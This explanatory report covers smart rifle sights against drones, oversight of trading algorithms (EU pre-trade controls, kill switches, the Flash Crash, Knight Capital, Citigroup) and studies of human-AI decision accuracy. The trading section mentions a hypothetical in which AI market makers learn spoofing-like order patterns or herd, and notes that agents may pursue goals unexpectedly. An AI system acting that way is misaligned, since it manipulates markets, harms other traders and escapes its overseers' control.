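Holding back the shot is optional. TWZ's *British Army Paratroopers Get Computerized Rifle Sights To Shoot Down Drones* describes it as a setting that the British Army uses, and a Smart Shooter executive told Task & Purpose (2026) that users can unlock the sight and fire at will. This is useful when soldiers fire near an enemy to make him take cover, or when they are attacked at a few metres and cannot wait for a computer to confirm the aim.

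### Hit rates and who measured them

The published hit rates come from different distances, targets and kinds of shooter, so they do not form a ranking.

| Who gave the figure | Target and distance | Shooters | Without the computer | With the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army Research Laboratory, by calculation | Size of a crouching man, 900 m | Highly trained snipers | 6% | 32% |
| TrackingPoint's chief executive | Size not given, 1,000 yards (914 m) | Military snipers without it, novices with it | 20–30% | About 70% |
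| RAF Regiment drone specialist | Drone, distance not given | Trained user | 0% | Up to 80% |
| Smart Shooter | Drones, up to 200 m | Dutch soldiers | Not given | All 67 targets, with up to three shots each |

Estimates of the hit rate for unaided snipers conflict. At almost the same distance, the Army's calculation gives 6 per cent and TrackingPoint's chief executive gave 20 to 30. A larger target or a calmer day could explain his higher figure, but he didn't specify the target size or the weather. The figures for TrackingPoint's rifle also conflict. The Washington Times published his estimate of 70 per cent for novices alongside a reporter's account that only one or two of about 70 people had missed. StrategyPage's *A Sniper Rifle With A Mind Of Its Own* (2014) attributes a figure of 90 per cent for ordinary soldiers to the US Army, but names no test report. The Army had bought six of the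 rifles, but only to try them out.

Army Technology reported that One Shot, a sniper sight developed for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, raised the chance of a first-round hit by 400 per cent and reduced the rounds needed for a first hit by 230 per cent. The second figure cannot be right as printed, because the number of rounds cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. The first is a fivefold increase, which is possible only if the unaided chance was 20 per cent or less.

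Shephard Media's *Dutch troops conduct more SMASH C-UAS trials* reports the Dutch result and attributes it to the manufacturer. Soldiers had up to three attempts at each target, so a perfect score did not require every shot to hit. If each shot hit independently 80 per cent of the time, soldiers would hit all 67 targets in more than half of such trials. The claim also counts only shots fired after the sight had locked on, so it does not show how often soldiers failed to get a lock. The result is roughly consistent with the British figure of up to 80 per cent, although that figure also came without a distance or a description of the test.

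In September 2020, American soldiers carried out a better comparison at Aberdeen Proving Ground, firing thousands of rounds with SMASH and with standard Army sights. *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) says the targets were fixed, pop-up and moving, at 25 to 400 metres. Shephard Media's *US Army puts SMASH 2000 to the test* adds that an Army office supervised the firing. Neither article reports results such as hit rates. The programme's project officer said only that the sight "could significantly improve" a soldier's performance and that the Army still had to collect the data.

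Such data are worth waiting for. The range finder in the Army's 1999 calculation was reputed to be accurate to 5 metres, but in field tests under easy conditions it was off by 3.4 to 9.3 per cent of the distance, or 24 to 65 metres at 700 metres. Weaver also thought that trials by soldiers generally overstated how well sniper rifles would perform.

Soldiers may also dislike a sight that works in theory. The US Army's new infantry rifles carry a different computing sight, the XM157. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester reported that soldiers had rated it poorly in trials, according to *Soldiers Give the Army's New Rifle Optic Low Ratings* (2025). The tester's office, DOT&E, stopped overseeing operational tests of the sight in July 2025 because the tests were complete, but that does not show that the complaints were resolved.

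### Rifles against drones

Small drones have given these sights a clearer purpose than long-range sniping did. A bullet takes about a fifth of a second to travel 150 metres, and in that time a drone crossing at 15 metres a second moves about 3 metres. The soldier must aim that far ahead of a target perhaps 30 centimetres wide, often without knowing its speed or distance. Wind matters much less over such a short flight, so a computer that tracks the drone and times the shot removes the main errors. TrackingPoint's rifle could not do this at 1,000 yards on a windy day.

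Warrant Officer Joe Cooke, who runs small-arms training for a British airborne brigade, told Forces News that medics and signallers on his course were shooting more accurately than they ever had. They probably had more to gain because they practise less than infantry soldiers. This was Cooke's impression from the range, and he gave no figures.

Armies have bought the sights in growing numbers. Britain first ordered 225 for £4.6 million, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*, and Forces News later reported about 500 in use across the three services. American soldiers trained with SMASH in Germany in June 2025 (Magana, 2025, *U.S. Soldiers train on the Smartshooter system during Project Flytrap*). The US Marine Corps planned to issue it from that October, starting with units due to deploy, according to Task & Purpose. Marines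 could still use the same rifle against targets on the ground, according to a Marine Corps statement in Marine Corps Times (2025).

More orders followed in 2026. *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026) reported that a Pentagon task force bought just over 200 sights for $6.1 million in March and that the Army awarded a $10.7 million contract in May. The Marine Corps added $3.4 million in June, according to *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (sUAS News, 2026). The largest contract so far, reported on 1 October in *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401* (Swagath, 2026), allows the Pentagon's counter-drone task force to order up to $150 million of the equipment, though it may spend much less.

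These purchases show that armies want the sights, but they are weaker evidence of how well the sights work than a published hit rate. Armies do not expect a rifle to stop every drone. Schogol describes a layered defence in which larger weapons engage drones farther away and soldiers with these sights shoot at those that get through. Calibre Defence (2025) drew a similar lesson from four rounds of American and British exercises that year, which produced no "silver bullet". Even a sight that misses one time in five could be worth having as the last layer of defence, because the soldier's alternative is an ordinary sight, which the RAF Regiment specialist considered useless against drones.

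### What the shooter still has to judge

A lock means the sight is following a particular shape in its image. According to Forces News, the British sight picks out a drone by movement such as turning rotors, but friendly drones have turning rotors too. The soldier needs a briefing, a radio message or some other source to know whose drone it is. The problem is harder on the ground, because a man carrying a rifle may be an enemy, an ally or someone trying to surrender. Under the law of armed conflict, whether a shot is lawful depends on facts like these and on who else is nearby. The computer can work out where to aim without this information.

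Better aim makes the choice of target more important, because people targeted by mistake are less likely to be saved by a miss. If a shooter picks the wrong target once in every 100 shots, 1,000 shots would produce an average of two wrongful hits with a 20 per cent chance of a hit, and almost six with a 58 per cent chance. Wrongful hits would remain 1 per cent of all hits, and fewer bullets would miss the target and fly towards something else.

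The situation can also change after the shooter squeezes the trigger but before the rifle fires. Suppose the computer fires two seconds after the squeeze, the bullet flies for one second, and the shooter needs half a second to notice a change and let go of the trigger. If a bystander steps into the line of fire during the first second and a half, the shooter can still stop the shot, but nobody can stop it during the second and a half that remains. The unstoppable period is just as long with an ordinary rifle, because it also includes the half-second before the shooter fires and the second of flight.

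So the delay need not reduce the shooter's control, provided that the shooter keeps watching for a reason to stop, such as the target dropping his weapon. The computer can correct for the target's movement, but it will not detect such a reason. Watching for one may be difficult, because the shooter is busy bringing the sight onto its mark, does not know exactly when the rifle will fire, and may regard the decision as already made. If this lengthens the shooter's reaction time from half a second to a second and a half, the period in which the shot can no longer be stopped grows to two and a half seconds.

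When a computer times the shot, the shooter approves it by squeezing the trigger and can withdraw that approval by letting go in the moment before the rifle fires. An army could test how well this works by changing the scene after soldiers squeeze the trigger and counting how many let go in time. No such test appears in the published accounts of the British, Dutch and American trials.

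## How trading algorithms place orders and how they are limited and stopped

Trading algorithms send many orders that nobody sees beforehand. How much this matters depends on what the algorithm does. An execution algorithm carries out a purchase or sale that a person has already decided on. A market-making algorithm continually offers to buy and to sell, and nobody decides on its individual trades beforehand.

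### Splitting a large order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares in a company at about €50 each, an order worth €10 million. Sellers on the exchange might be offering 2,000 shares at €50.00, another 3,000 at €50.01 and a few thousand more at each higher price. A single order for 200,000 shares would use up these offers and push up the price the fund pays. So the fund's trader gives the order to an execution algorithm, which buys the shares in small pieces through the day. Traders call the whole order the parent order and the pieces child orders.

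One common type of execution algorithm aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). This is the average price of all the day's trades in the share, in which larger trades count for more. If trade $i$ is for $v_i$ shares at price $p_i$, then

$$\text{VWAP} = \frac{\sum p_i v_i}{\sum v_i}$$

If the fund buys the same fraction of the market's volume in every period, at that period's average price, it pays exactly the VWAP, whether the price rises or falls. Nobody knows the day's volume in advance, so the algorithm uses a forecast, usually based on volume in recent weeks. The example below uses invented figures, including a forecast that 4 million shares will trade in the whole market.

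| Period | Expected share of the day's volume | Shares the algorithm buys | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00–10:00 | 14% | 28,000 | €50.00 |
| 10:00–12:00 | 20% | 40,000 | €50.20 |
| 12:00–14:00 | 15% | 30,000 | €50.40 |
| 14:00–16:00 | 26% | 52,000 | €50.10 |
| 16:00–17:30 | 25% | 50,000 | €49.90 |

The algorithm pays €50.10 on average, which equals the VWAP if the forecast was right. If news breaks late in the day and twice as many shares as expected trade after 16:00, more of the market's trading happens at the low closing price, and the VWAP falls to €50.06. The algorithm has kept to its schedule but paid 4 cents per share more than the VWAP, or about €8,000 in total.

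The algorithm also has to split the shares within each period. It might buy the first 28,000 in 100 smaller "child orders" averaging 280 shares, one about every 36 seconds, and vary their size and timing so that other traders don't recognise the pattern. At that average size, the full order takes about 700 child orders. The algorithm usually offers slightly less than the seller's price first, and pays the seller's price only when it falls behind schedule.

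A person could approve all 700 child orders in about two hours spread over the day, at ten seconds each, but would have little to judge, because the size and timing of each one follow from the parent order and the schedule. Human judgement is more useful for the parent order, where someone has to decide which share to buy, how many to buy, by when and at what maximum price.

Having a person approve each order would not exempt a firm from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors, treats trading as algorithmic if a program sets the price, timing or quantity of an order, even when a trader must authorise the order before it goes out. It sets this out in its guidance for supervisors and firms, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

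Firms have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in these algorithms, mostly to make the forecasts. The review *AI in Trading* (2026) by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body led by market firms, describes a VWAP algorithm in which AI predicts prices and volumes while ordinary rules split and schedule the order. A bad forecast in such a system costs the fund something like the €8,000 above, but it cannot make the program buy the wrong share.

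### Why nobody can approve a market maker's orders

A market maker earns money by buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one. Suppose its algorithm offers to buy 1,000 shares at €49.99 and to sell 1,000 at €50.01. If one investor sells it 1,000 shares and another buys 1,000 from it, the market maker earns €20. Investors gain because they can trade at once instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade.

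The market maker can lose money when its prices are out of date. If news makes the share worth €50.05 and a faster trader buys at €50.01 before the algorithm has changed its offer, the market maker loses €40, as much as it earns from two successful pairs of trades. The algorithm therefore replaces its offers whenever related prices move. It also adjusts them to its holdings, for example by lowering both prices to attract buyers after it has bought more than it has sold.

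In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured how long traders' races to trade at an out-of-date price or cancel it lasted. They used London Stock Exchange messages from 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which showed who lost each race as well as who won. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. If a person needed only one second to approve each new price, that would be 100,000 times as long as a race lasting 10 millionths of a second.

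If a market maker waited for a person to approve each order, it would lose money on outdated prices and have to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices to compensate, so investors would pay more to trade. People instead choose which shares the algorithm trades, how wide a gap it quotes and how many shares it may hold.

### What faster trading has done to costs

The best-known evidence that algorithms make trading cheaper comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. The exchange began to publish its best prices automatically instead of having staff enter them, which gave algorithms faster information. Different groups of shares got the new system at different times, so *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) could compare shares that already had it with shares that did not. This comparison separates the system's effect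 from anything that affected the whole market that month.

One study measured algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded. Among the largest companies, each $100 fall in the value traded per message narrowed the gap between the best buying and selling prices by about half a basis point (0.005 per cent), but there was no clear effect for smaller companies. The data came from a period of generally rising prices, and the study left open whether algorithms would help as much in a turbulent market.

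Aquilina and colleagues also found that races took place about once a minute in each of London's largest shares and made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that these races add about half a basis point to the cost of trading, or €500 on the pension fund's €10 million, and that ending them would reduce the market's cost of liquidity by 17 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Automation lets a market maker keep its prices up to date and quote a narrower gap between its buying and selling prices, but being a few microseconds faster than a rival mostly moves money from one firm to another. An exchange could remove that advantage by collecting orders and matching them in an auction every tenth of a second, though this would still be too fast for a person to approve orders.

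### The limits on each order

Nobody can check every order, so EU law requires firms to use five automatic pre-trade controls. Each firm sets its own limits, so the ones below are invented to suit the pension fund's order.

| Control | Illustrative limit | Mistake it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Between €49 and €51 per share | A trader types €500 instead of €50.00 |
| Maximum order value | €15 million for the parent order, €50,000 for each child order | A trader picks a share that costs €500 and orders 200,000 of them |
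| Maximum order volume | 300,000 shares for the parent order, 1,000 for each child order | A trader types 2,000,000 instead of 200,000 |
| Maximum message limit | 20 orders, changes and cancellations per second | A faulty program floods the exchange |
| Repeated execution throttle | The strategy switches off after 1,000 child orders | A program keeps buying after the order is complete |

After the throttle automatically switches off a strategy, a designated employee must switch it back on.

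ESMA expects firms to apply the limits on value and volume to the parent order as well as the child orders. Otherwise an order for 10 million shares could pass unnoticed, because the program would split it into child orders of 280 shares, each within its limit. ESMA also wants firms to keep a running total of the child orders sent, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot buy more than the parent order specified.

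The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. ESMA recommends that overriding it take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. A hard block rejects the order. For the pension fund's order, the firm might set a soft block at €12 million and a hard block at €15 million. ESMA says traders should not be able to get past a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order into smaller ones. Staff from trading, risk management and compliance should set the limits together.

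EU rules require hard blocks, while soft blocks are only strongly recommended. ESMA's non-binding briefing followed a 2024 review in which national supervisors found that most firms had built in pre-trade controls, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA gives no figures for suitable limits, and a hard block does little good if the firm sets it far above any order it would normally send. ESMA asks firms to count how often each control triggers, and a count that stays at zero could reveal such a limit.

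A firm that buys an algorithm from another company remains "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the EU rules, according to ESMA. It must understand how the algorithm works, help set its limits, and be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

### Kill functions and trading halts

Pre-trade controls check each order, but an algorithm can still do damage with orders that each pass these checks. EU rules therefore require firms to monitor their algorithms during trading. Both the trader in charge and a second person or team, from risk management or an independent control function, must do this. ESMA would not accept the head of the trading desk in the second role, because that person is not independent of the traders. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it.

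The strongest response is the kill function, which every firm must be able to use immediately to cancel any or all of its open orders on any or all exchanges. It does not reverse completed trades. If the pension fund's broker uses it at noon, the fund keeps the 68,000 shares it has bought and still needs 132,000. A market maker that uses it may be left holding shares it meant to sell seconds later, so staff may hesitate to use it.

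Exchanges can stop trading for everyone. In the United States, all share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless the fall comes late in the afternoon. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. There are also limits for single shares: those of most large companies cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. EU law also requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price movement.

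A halt of several minutes gives people time to find out what has happened and decide whether to trade, which they can't do while prices change every few microseconds.

### Whether the trader or the limit has the last word

ESMA says that traders should not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless staff have first thoroughly reviewed the limits behind it. This rule seems to conflict with FMSB's statement, in a review published the same month, that "oversight and intervention ultimately rest with human traders".

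The Standards Board's and ESMA's positions are compatible because they concern different powers. The Standards Board describes the power to interrupt, which lets a trader cancel orders or switch off an algorithm at any time. ESMA restricts the power to approve trading beyond the firm's limits. A trader can therefore always reduce the firm's trading alone, but needs other people's agreement to exceed those limits. The Standards Board also accepts such limits, describing them as independent controls that sit outside the AI and check its output before it reaches the market.

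People still make the final decision on a blocked order. Sometimes a client really does want to buy €20 million of a share, and EU rules allow a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for that specific trade. The risk management function must first check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This takes longer than clicking past a warning, but a genuine client order can usually wait a few minutes.

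The Standards Board's phrase "human traders" overstates the traders' role. The second monitor must be independent of them, and the throttle switches off a strategy automatically. "Human staff" would have been more accurate.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

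At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used an execution algorithm that sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the market's volume over the previous minute, and it set no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size by the same company, partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

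The algorithm's weakness was that volume can rise even when no more people want to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. If this raised the market's volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the algorithm would have sold 2,700 a minute instead of 900, even though much of the extra volume was the same contracts being resold. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holding by only about 200.

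The E-mini fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Stops at individual firms had a worse effect. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether it was safe to resume. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed most buyers and sellers of individual shares from the market. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier. The five-second pause worked better partly because it stopped everyone at once, so no one could sell while the buyers were missing.

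The cause of the crash remains disputed. The exchange's operator argued that the company's sales were too small a part of the market to explain the fall. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom the regulators' report had not mentioned, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. A minimum sale price would have limited the algorithm's contribution, whatever its size, but the company had not set one.

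### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight prepared for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange by installing new code on the servers that sent out its orders. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new service used the same signal that switched the old code on.

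The old code split parent orders into child orders, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted the shares already traded, so the code could not detect when an order was complete. On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the faulty server after the market opened. Knight's system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks over roughly 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million.

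Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the trading system kept sending orders. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, because the old code on those servers then started to run too.

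People at Knight could interrupt the system, but they did not know what was wrong and had no procedure telling them to stop it first and investigate later. The SEC found that the firm had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. ESMA now expects firms to make this comparison by adding up the child orders and checking the total against the parent order. At Knight, this check would have worked without anyone understanding the fault, because the total would have exceeded the parent order's size within seconds.

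### Citigroup's mistaken order of 2 May 2022

A final notice that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in May 2024 describes a human error at Citigroup, where the software worked as designed. A trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but he entered the order incorrectly and created one worth $444 billion.

Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. He overrode them all without having to read the rest. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which began to sell it in small pieces. It had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply for a few minutes in several European countries, with the worst falls in the Nordic markets. The falls prompted the review that led to ESMA's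 briefing.

The trader's approval added almost nothing, because he had not read the description of the order he was approving. A single line showing the order's total value would probably have been more useful than the 711 warnings. ESMA's recommendation that traders re-enter the details might have helped, but someone who has misunderstood a field on the screen may fill it in wrongly twice.

Citigroup had no hard block on the value of the whole basket. Even a limit of $5.8 billion, 100 times the size of the intended sale, would have rejected the order. The FCA also found that the firm's monitoring staff took too long to pass on alerts. The FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

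Splitting the order limited the harm. Because the algorithm sold gradually, less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion had been sold when the trader cancelled, so cancelling still prevented most of the sales. At Knight, the program traded so quickly that a person's ability to interrupt it was almost useless without an automatic stop.

### Whether human review can keep pace with AI

Supervisors and firms revisited the question of human review in 2026 because of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person in the loop for all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She added that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, although this could change quickly. Her source for current use was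 the Standards Board's review, which draws on discussions with the Board's own members, so her speech does not independently confirm the review.

Banks and insurers had made similar points at meetings in late 2025, telling the Bank of England (2026) that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. The Bank and the FCA also run a consortium of financial firms, technology companies and academics. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' concern that human review might become "increasingly strained" as firms move AI from the back office into markets. In the June 2026 minutes, members described human review as widely used but not practical everywhere, and suggested war games to look for failures in advance. These are opinions from private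 discussions, and nobody offered figures on how many errors reviewers catch.

In market making, people became unable to review each order long before AI agents appeared. AI makes it harder to control a program by approving it before it starts. A conventional program gives the same answer to the same input, so its tests are a fair guide to what it will do. Consortium members pointed out that AI systems may give different answers to the same input. A model can also change after someone has approved it. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting a model after retraining it, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

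Firms' limited understanding of their AI is another weakness. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 34 per cent of financial firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 per cent said they understood it only partly. The survey covered much more than trading, but a person who only partly understands a program is poorly placed to approve it.

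The Standards Board considers a hypothetical case in which two firms let AI market makers learn from their own results in the corporate bond market. Both programs might stop quoting at the same moment, as many firms did in the Flash Crash. One might treat a price rise caused by its own buying as a signal to buy more. A program might also learn to get better prices by placing large orders and quickly cancelling them, which is roughly what Sarao did on purpose. Limits on order size would not catch this if each order was within the limit, so the Standards Board wants separate controls that look for forbidden patterns.

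Some consortium members doubted that kill switches and trading halts would work fast enough against AI. Others worried that a switch could itself cause harm, for example by shutting down a system that payments depend on. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to trading halts or kill switches, in case faulty AI models cause a collapse. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which designs make agents herd.

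In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, published its final recommendations on AI. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that firms should define when an agent must ask for human approval, based on the risk of each use. The FSB also dropped a suggestion in its June draft that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The recommendations consist of 12 non-binding practices, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026).

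Officials had already been moving away from having a person approve every action an agent takes. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to keep overall accountability. A firm can be accountable for everything an agent does while approving only some of its actions.

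Choosing which actions need approval is harder. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* describes a useful test from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which is whether a person would detect a problem and be able to fix it before it caused harm. The pension fund's parent order passes because a trader who sees its total value has time to correct it before the first purchase. A market maker's price change fails, whether AI or an ordinary program makes it.

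## When a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone

A radiologist usually has time to check a program's reading of a scan, whereas a market maker's prices go out of date before anyone can check them. The check improves the diagnosis only if the radiologist can tell when the program is wrong.

Augmentation means that a person with a machine does better than the same person without it. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a doctor gets 70 per cent of diagnoses right alone and 80 per cent with a program's help, while the program alone gets 90 per cent. This is augmentation without synergy, and patients would get more correct diagnoses from the program by itself. If the law requires a doctor to decide, augmentation may be the most the hospital can achieve. A hospital that is free to choose needs to know whether the doctor and program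 together are more accurate than the program alone.

### What the experiments of 2020 to 2023 found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scoring, the paper compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

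On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, so the experiments showed augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combinations scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever partner was better alone, so there was no synergy on average.

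The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for each task. In classifying bird photographs, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

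In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, will struggle to notice when the AI has misjudged one. This explanation is plausible, but the pooled experiments did not test it directly.

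Designers often try to help by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer, but neither made a significant difference on average. The kind of task mattered more. Human-AI combinations lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options (−0.27). There was a gain of 0.19 on tasks such as writing text or making images, but it could have been due to chance.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because the AI systems tested date from 2023 or earlier. The participants ranged from doctors to paid online workers, and the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. But the choice of baseline still matters. A maker who reports only that doctors were more accurate with its program than without it has not shown that they were more accurate than the program alone.

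### When overruling the machine helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what synergy requires when a person and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question and a final decision follows. Assume that whenever the two agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The final decision can then differ from the machine's answer only when the person overrules the machine. A correct overruling removes one of the machine's errors, and a mistaken one adds an error. With $N$ cases in all,

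$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{machine's accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct overrulings} - \text{mistaken overrulings}}{N}$$

The same reasoning applies when the person gives up an answer and accepts the machine's:

$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{person's accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct switches} - \text{mistaken switches}}{N}$$

Synergy requires the final decision to be more accurate than the machine alone and more accurate than the person alone. Campagner and colleagues call the first requirement human correction, meaning that when the final decision follows the person against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right. They call the second algorithmic correction. If the machine is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because a final decision that is more accurate than the machine is also more accurate than the person.

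In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema this evening, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. However, people can also see an exception where there is none. They may decide that the professor looks tired and will stay at home, even though tired professors go to the cinema about as often as the formula predicts.

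Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the machine's answer and then made a final decision. They found synergy in three. The table gives the counts for two of the seven studies. There was no synergy when radiologists classified knee scans with advice from a simulated AI, but there was when endoscopists assessed videos of bowel growths with a real AI tool.

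| | Knee scans | Bowel videos |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Doctors' first answers correct | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Machine's answers correct | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Final decisions correct | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Doctor overruled the machine: right / wrong | 202 / 238 | 954 / 251 |
| Doctor switched to the machine's answer: right / wrong | 46 / 21 | 827 / 540 |
| Doctor departed from a shared answer: right / wrong | 1 / 11 | 245 / 173 |

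In the knee study, overruling the machine led to a net loss of 36 correct decisions (202 − 238). The radiologists lost another 10 by changing answers on which they and the machine had agreed, which the simple formula does not account for. Their final decisions therefore included 46 fewer correct ones than the machine's, a difference of 3.0 percentage points, but 15 more than their first answers, so the study found augmentation without synergy. In the bowel study, the doctors gained a net 703 correct decisions by overruling the machine and 72 by changing agreed answers. Their final decisions included 775 more correct ones than the machine's and 359 more than their first answers.

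The doctors in the two studies differed most in how well they chose when to keep their own answer after the machine disagreed. The radiologist kept it in 91 per cent of the disagreements where the radiologist was right and the machine wrong, and almost as often, in 84 per cent, where the machine was right and the radiologist wrong. The endoscopists kept their answer in 64 per cent of the disagreements where they were right and in only 23 per cent of those where they were wrong.

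In all four studies without synergy, the doctors kept their first answer in most of their disagreements with the machine, from 68 per cent to 87 per cent in the knee study. They overruled the machine often but chose the cases badly, and encouraging them to challenge it more would probably have made the results worse. Campagner and colleagues, who made these counts, call the failure of synergy with a strong machine a "dominance trap" and suggest that people who rely too much on such a machine stop correcting it, but that explanation does not fit the counts well.

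Synergy occurred only in the three studies where the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the machine, as the older meta-analysis would predict. Seven studies of different tasks cannot show why, and a simulated AI may make different errors from a real one.

### Letting a program choose whose answer to use

If people are poor at deciding when to overrule a machine, a program could decide instead whose answer to use. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this with questions that tested specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long documents and detecting deception. They gave the questions to GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and to more than 420 people recruited online. Both gave a confidence rating with each answer. One rule used the people's answer only when their confidence was above one threshold and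 the AI's was below another. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds on 40 per cent of the questions and tested the rules on the rest.

On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best rule reached 69.3 per cent, 0.4 points (about four questions) more than the AI alone. A difference that small could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had only a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

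Combining the two could add little accuracy, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Even a rule that picked the right answer whenever either had it would have scored only about 78 per cent. The actual rules scored far lower because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The rules used the AI's answer for 93 to 99 per cent of all questions.

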